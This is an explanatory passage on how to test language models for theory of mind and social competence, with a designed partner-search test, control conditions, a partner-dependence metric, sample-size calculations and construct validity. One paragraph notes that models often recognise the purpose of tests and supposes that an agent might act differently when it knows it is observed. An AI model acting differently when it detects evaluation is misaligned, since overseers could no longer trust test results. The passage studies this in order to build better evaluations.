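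Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. This definition doesn't require saying that a machine knows anything, but it could let people excuse any failure by blaming the conditions. If an agent ignores its partner, for example, someone can always suppose that it would have listened in better circumstances. That explanation is credible only if someone identifies a specific obstacle and the agent does better once the tester removes it.

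A success needs checking too. An agent that uses the meaning of a hint should change its choice when the meaning changes, and keep it when only the wording does. An agent that opens the red box when it hears "red", but not when it hears "the colour of a ripe tomato", may only be matching words.

### Two ways to misread a score

In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

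The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* how later studies challenged this result. In 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, which happened only in the scene with the helper. When the group varied which scenes included the bounce, the infants preferred the character paired with it. The original study's first author replied that the new scenes made it hard to see that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

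The second group suspected that the infants merely liked bouncing and that the original researchers had mistaken this for a social skill. The reply argued that the second group had made the opposite error, denying a skill that the display kept infants from showing. Researchers who test language models can make either error.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe how a model could pass a false-belief test without tracking beliefs. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the rooms would expose this. If Anne leaves the fork in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, a model that relies on where forks belong will wrongly predict that Anne will look in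 the kitchen.

The second error is easy to make when people and models take a test under different conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. GPT-4's three-token limit in the test with coloured boxes may have similarly lowered its score.

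Even a well-aimed trick question can lead to the second error. The transparent bag of popcorn was meant to show that models did not really follow beliefs. But a model also fails that question if it does not connect "transparent" with being able to see inside, which has little to do with understanding minds. Hu and colleagues point out that people also did worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models.

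### "It was trained on human text"

Some people think no test is needed, because the way language models learn already settles the matter. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A language model acquired its social behaviour by learning to reproduce text that people wrote.
2. Behaviour that a system acquires by reproducing what others do is imitation.
3. Imitation is not social competence.
4. So the social behaviour of a language model is not social competence.

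The first premise is mostly true. Developers also train models by rewarding results, and a few have begun to train them with other agents, but human text still supplies most of what a model learns from. However, the premise describes what training rewarded, which does not determine how the network learned to do it. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small networks trained on examples of modular addition (the kind used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2). Training rewarded these networks for reproducing the examples, and they learned to do so both by memorising answers and by forming a general procedure for adding.

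The argument fails because "imitation" changes meaning between the second premise and the third. In the second premise, it refers to where a behaviour came from. The third premise is plausible only if the word refers to how the behaviour works now, as when a parrot says hello.

We can distinguish competence from imitation in people. A child first says "sorry" because adults say it and tell the child to. A few years later, the child says it to the person who got hurt, finds another way to make up when the word is not enough, and may refuse to say it if someone else was to blame. We don't call these later apologies mere imitation just because the child first learned the word by copying adults.

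A defender of the argument can reply that children copy people who are in the room and reacting to them, while a language model learns from a record of other people's conversations. This difference is real and might explain particular weaknesses, such as not asking a partner for missing information. But it establishes the conclusion only if nobody can acquire social competence without live practice, which the argument assumes without showing.

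A language model has probably read hundreds of accounts of the Sally-Anne test, unlike a four-year-old who passes it. Passing is therefore weaker evidence of competence in the model than in the child. This is a good reason to give models harder tests, but we can't infer from it how they will do on them.

Millière and Rathkopf discuss a related claim, that human cognition is the only proper standard for a system trained on human data. They accept human abilities as the place to start looking, but not as conditions that a model has to meet. A model could be competent at addition by using a general method that no person uses, but not by using a table of memorised sums, which would fail on new numbers.

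A test should therefore check whether the behaviour responds to the particular partner, carries over to new situations and stays the same under changes that should not affect it. Someone may have learned from a parent to say "I'm sorry for your loss" at funerals. They are reciting if they say it to the undertaker as well as the widow. But if they notice that the widow would rather talk about the garden, and are just as considerate at a hospital bedside, that is evidence of competence even though they copied the phrase.

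### What behaviour leaves open

Even if an agent does all this, one could still object that behaviour alone cannot establish understanding. In the mirror test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and touches its own head. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who has heard of this test and programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, but nobody should conclude that it recognises itself, or that the test was worthless for children.

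This robot would fail a second test with a blue dot, but a better robot would pass it. Each new test rules out only some tricks. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a model gives the answers that people give from whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They think much of the dispute over theory of mind in language models comes from confusing these two questions, and that researchers should concentrate on the computation.

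The objection applies to people as well, since nobody observes anyone else's understanding directly. We usually accept behaviour as evidence of understanding because other people are built like us and have learned in similar ways. We can't assume the same of a language model, so evidence from inside the model would be very useful.

The easiest approach is to ask the model how it reached its answer. Mitchell's group did this with puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. When they produced the right grid, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. This suggests that some of the models' right answers came from unintended rules, although a model may state a rule that it did not use.

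Researchers can look at the network's internal activity instead. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues, who found information about true and false beliefs in the internal representations of language models. This is suggestive, but Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can sometimes decode a feature that contributes little to what the network does. Similarly, a thermometer on a bakery wall can indicate whether the oven is on without affecting how the oven works.

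An intervention would be more convincing. For the agent whose partner wrongly thinks the passport is on the desk, a researcher would first look for a pattern of activity that varies with where the partner thinks the passport is. The researcher would then change only that pattern, to the one that occurs when the partner knows the passport is in the drawer. If the agent stops telling its partner about the drawer but can still find the passport itself, it was probably using a representation of the partner's belief. If its behavior doesn't change, the pattern, like the thermometer, probably reflected the partner's belief without affecting what the agent did.

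The agent might still lack real understanding, particularly if that means a conscious experience of grasping something. But an experiment can test this claim only if the person making it can say what difference real understanding would make, inside the model or outside it. In practice, outside researchers usually cannot inspect or alter the internal activity of a commercial model, so most tests will have to rely on behaviour.

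### A test from start to finish

Suppose a language agent has to find the salt in an unfamiliar kitchen. Four closed jars stand on a shelf. Two have blue lids and two have red lids, and each pair has a tall jar and a short one. A program shuffles their positions and puts the salt in one of them at random. Only the agent's partner knows which. The partner begins with a description that fits two jars, such as "It has a blue lid". The agent may then ask the partner one yes-or-no question before it has to open a jar. Nobody tells the agent whether it was right, and the harness clears the agent's memory after each episode.

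An agent that ignores its partner will find the salt in 25% of episodes. One that uses only the description will find it in 50%. One that also asks whether the jar is tall, and uses the answer, can find it every time.

A high score in this game would still have several possible explanations. The tester therefore runs other versions, each of which can rule one out:

| Version | What the tester changes | Rival explanation |
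|---|---|---|
| Partner absent | The agent sees the jars but gets no messages | Something about the jars gives the answer away |
| Partner replayed | The messages come from a recording | The agent uses the partner's words but gains nothing from the exchange |
| Cues shuffled | The partner describes a jar picked at random | The agent does better merely because somebody talks to it |
| New partners | People, and agents from other developers, give the cues | The agent has learned one partner's script |
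| New context | Four computer folders replace the jars, and one contains a contract | The agent has learned a routine for jars |
| Role reversed | The agent knows where the salt is and guides its partner | The agent knows only the searcher's moves |
| Recognition check | The tester asks the model, separately, what the instructions are for | The agent does what it has read that subjects in such tests do |
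| One agent with all the information | The harness tells the agent which jar it is | Failures come from the format or from opening the jar |
| Human group | People play through the same text interface | The task is unclear or too hard for anybody |

The recording needs some care. If it came from an episode with the salt in the same jar, the recorded answer might still help. The tester should instead use earlier episodes that began with the same description, and in which the salt was in the same jar only half the time. "It has a blue lid" is then still true, but the yes or no that follows carries no information. An agent that found the salt in every live episode should fall to about 50%. If it scores 50% with both the live partner and the recording, its question did it no good. (The shadow in the experiment with blindfolded pairs served a similar purpose.)

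Shuffling the cues is a better control than removing the partner, although both are useful. Without a partner, the agent has a shorter prompt and nobody to question, so it may open the first jar, and its score could fall for reasons other than the missing information. Shuffling removes only the link between the cues and the salt. The conversation is as long and as responsive as before, and the partner still answers every question correctly for the jar it was told to describe.

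New partners matter because agents can do well together by using a private code, which is also why researchers use cross-play. Some of the new partners should describe jars in ways the agent has not seen before, perhaps by calling one "the fat little fellow".

Reversing the roles is less informative with language agents than with reinforcement-learning agents, because a language model has been trained on many examples of people giving directions. The tester can make the test harder by telling the agent that its partner sees the kitchen in black and white. A good guide would then say where the jar stands on the shelf, since "It has a blue lid" would not help the partner find it. With a reinforcement-learning agent, the right comparison is again an agent that practised alone, as in MarblePass.

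The models will probably recognise the test. In an audit reported in *The PIMMUR Principles*, models identified the purpose of studies based on strategic games in about 84% of cases, the highest rate for any kind of study. Recognising the test does not reveal where the salt is, because a program places it at random, but an agent that recognises an experiment on cooperation might listen more carefully. To check for this, the tester could make the same search part of a long cooking job and see whether the score falls.

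Published tests have a further problem, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". A company may train its model on the questions the model got wrong, so that it passes them without getting better at the task in general. Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models that nobody can alter between tests.

The human group should face the same conditions as the agents. Firestone describes a neural network that labelled images "crossword puzzle" or "bagel" when they looked like meaningless patterns to people. The network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict. The network's labels were thus weaker evidence of a deep difference in vision than they first seemed. In the kitchen test, people should therefore read the same text as the agent, without a picture, and both should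 get the same instructions and practice.

The test should include a human group, because some people would surely waste their question or forget which jar the answer ruled out. Without that group, we might wrongly assume that people would always find the salt. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this kind of mistake "anthropofabulation", which means scoring others against an inflated idea of human competence.

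### Partner dependence

Partner dependence measures how much of an agent's success comes from the information its partner gives. It is the success rate with true cues minus the success rate with shuffled cues:

$$D=P(\text{success}\mid\text{true cues})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{shuffled cues})$$

The following data are invented. Each row gives successes in 100 episodes with true cues and 100 with shuffled cues:

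| Invented data | True cues | Shuffled cues | Partner dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 75 | 30 | 45 points |
| Agent B | 75 | 55 | 20 points |
| People | 92 | 26 | 66 points |

The two agents find the salt equally often when the partner is truthful, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. But Agent B still succeeds in 55 episodes when the partner's cues are uninformative, far more than the 25 expected from guessing. This could happen if the program sometimes mentioned, by mistake, a few white grains beneath the right jar, and Agent B had noticed. Agent B would then be finding the salt by a sensible method that requires no social skill.

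Agent B might still be able to use its partner fully but prefer the grains. Its low partner dependence shows only how it performed in a flawed kitchen. To measure its competence, the tester would have to remove the grains and run the test again.

Partner dependence also has an upper limit that varies with the number of options. With four jars, an agent that always follows its partner would score 100% with true cues and 25% with shuffled ones, a difference of 75 points. With two jars the limit would be 50 points, so raw values are not comparable across tests with different numbers of options.

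High partner dependence does not show good judgement either. An agent that believes everything it hears would score highest, and so would a short program that looks for the words "blue" and "tall". The versions of the test with new partners and a new context can expose the program. To expose the gullible agent, the test needs a partner who sometimes makes mistakes that the agent could notice.

### How many episodes it takes

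With few episodes, chance alone could produce Agent B's 20-point difference. Before running the test, the tester should calculate how many episodes it takes to detect a difference of that size. This requires first choosing a significance level and a power. The significance level is how often the tester is willing to report a difference when there is none, customarily 5%. The power is how often the test should detect a real difference, commonly 80%.

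If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, the number of episodes needed in each condition is approximately

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constants come from the normal distribution: 1.96 goes with a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 with 80% power. For rates of 75% and 55%, the average is 65%, and

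$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.455}+0.842\sqrt{0.435}\right)^2}{0.20^2}=\frac{(1.322+0.555)^2}{0.04}\approx 88.1$$

The tester therefore needs 89 episodes with true cues and 89 with shuffled cues. Telling 75% from 65% takes 329 episodes per condition, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

GPT-4 produced these same rates in its two tests with coloured boxes, but each test used only 20 rooms. By the same approximation, tests of this size would detect a real 20-point difference only about one time in four.

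The formula assumes that episodes are independent, which they often are not. We may learn a lot about one new partner from 89 episodes with it, but little about new partners in general. Suppose ten partners play nine episodes each, and results with the same partner have a correlation of 0.1. The 90 episodes are then equivalent to only 90/(1 + 8 × 0.1) = 50 independent ones. It would be better to spread the same number of episodes over more partners.

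The tester should also decide in advance which comparison matters most. The ten versions of the kitchen test, counting the original, allow 45 pairwise comparisons. Even if none of the differences were real, about two would be significant at the 5% level on average.

### Whether the score deserves its name

Even a flawless kitchen test would measure only how well agents find salt with a partner's help. Calling the result "social competence" is a further claim. It depends on what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is named after.

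Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how developers of language-model benchmarks deal with this question. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned concepts that are contested or lack a clear definition. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

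The reviewers had to make many judgement calls, and when two of them coded the same article, they agreed only moderately (κ = 0.52). They also counted fairly weak support as evidence, including developers' own suggestions that their design captured what users want, so the 53.4% figure may be too high. The review stops before the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, and practice may have improved since.

Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely, measuring its parts separately, and isolating any other skills the task requires. The version of the kitchen test that gives the agent all the information measures those other skills. If an agent told exactly which jar to open succeeds only 80% of the time, a score of 75% with a partner is very good.

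A test should also agree with other tests of the same ability, and agree less with tests of other abilities. The title of *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) names a stronger requirement. A nomological network is a theory of how an ability relates to other abilities and to things we can observe, and it makes predictions that could turn out false. One prediction might be that agents with high partner dependence in the kitchen will also do well at Hanabi with strangers, but not especially well at arithmetic.

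Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so two tests can agree simply because both reflect model size. Agreement between tests is therefore weaker evidence that they measure the same ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found this problem in statistical methods that psychologists use to infer human abilities from test scores. When applied to a large collection of benchmark results, these methods extracted a dominant "ability" that seemed to be mostly a proxy for language model size.

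In Kearns's alternative, a model's size can affect its abilities, which in turn can affect its scores, with some measurement error. This alternative fitted the data better on measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than a method that uses size and performance but ignores measurement error. So if two tests of theory of mind agree across small and large models, a researcher should check whether they still agree among models of similar size.

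Qi and colleagues took unusual care over construct validity when they built NICE, the benchmark in which models rank possible replies. They tied each item to a single facet of social ability. Twelve evaluators who had not written the items rated them for clarity, fit and neutrality, and the team revised any item that scored below a set threshold. This is good evidence that the items cover what experts mean by social intelligence, but it doesn't show that a model which ranks written replies well will also ask a partner a useful question. One could test this by giving NICE and the kitchen test to the same models and checking whether those that do better on the communication items also gain more from a live partner than from a recording.
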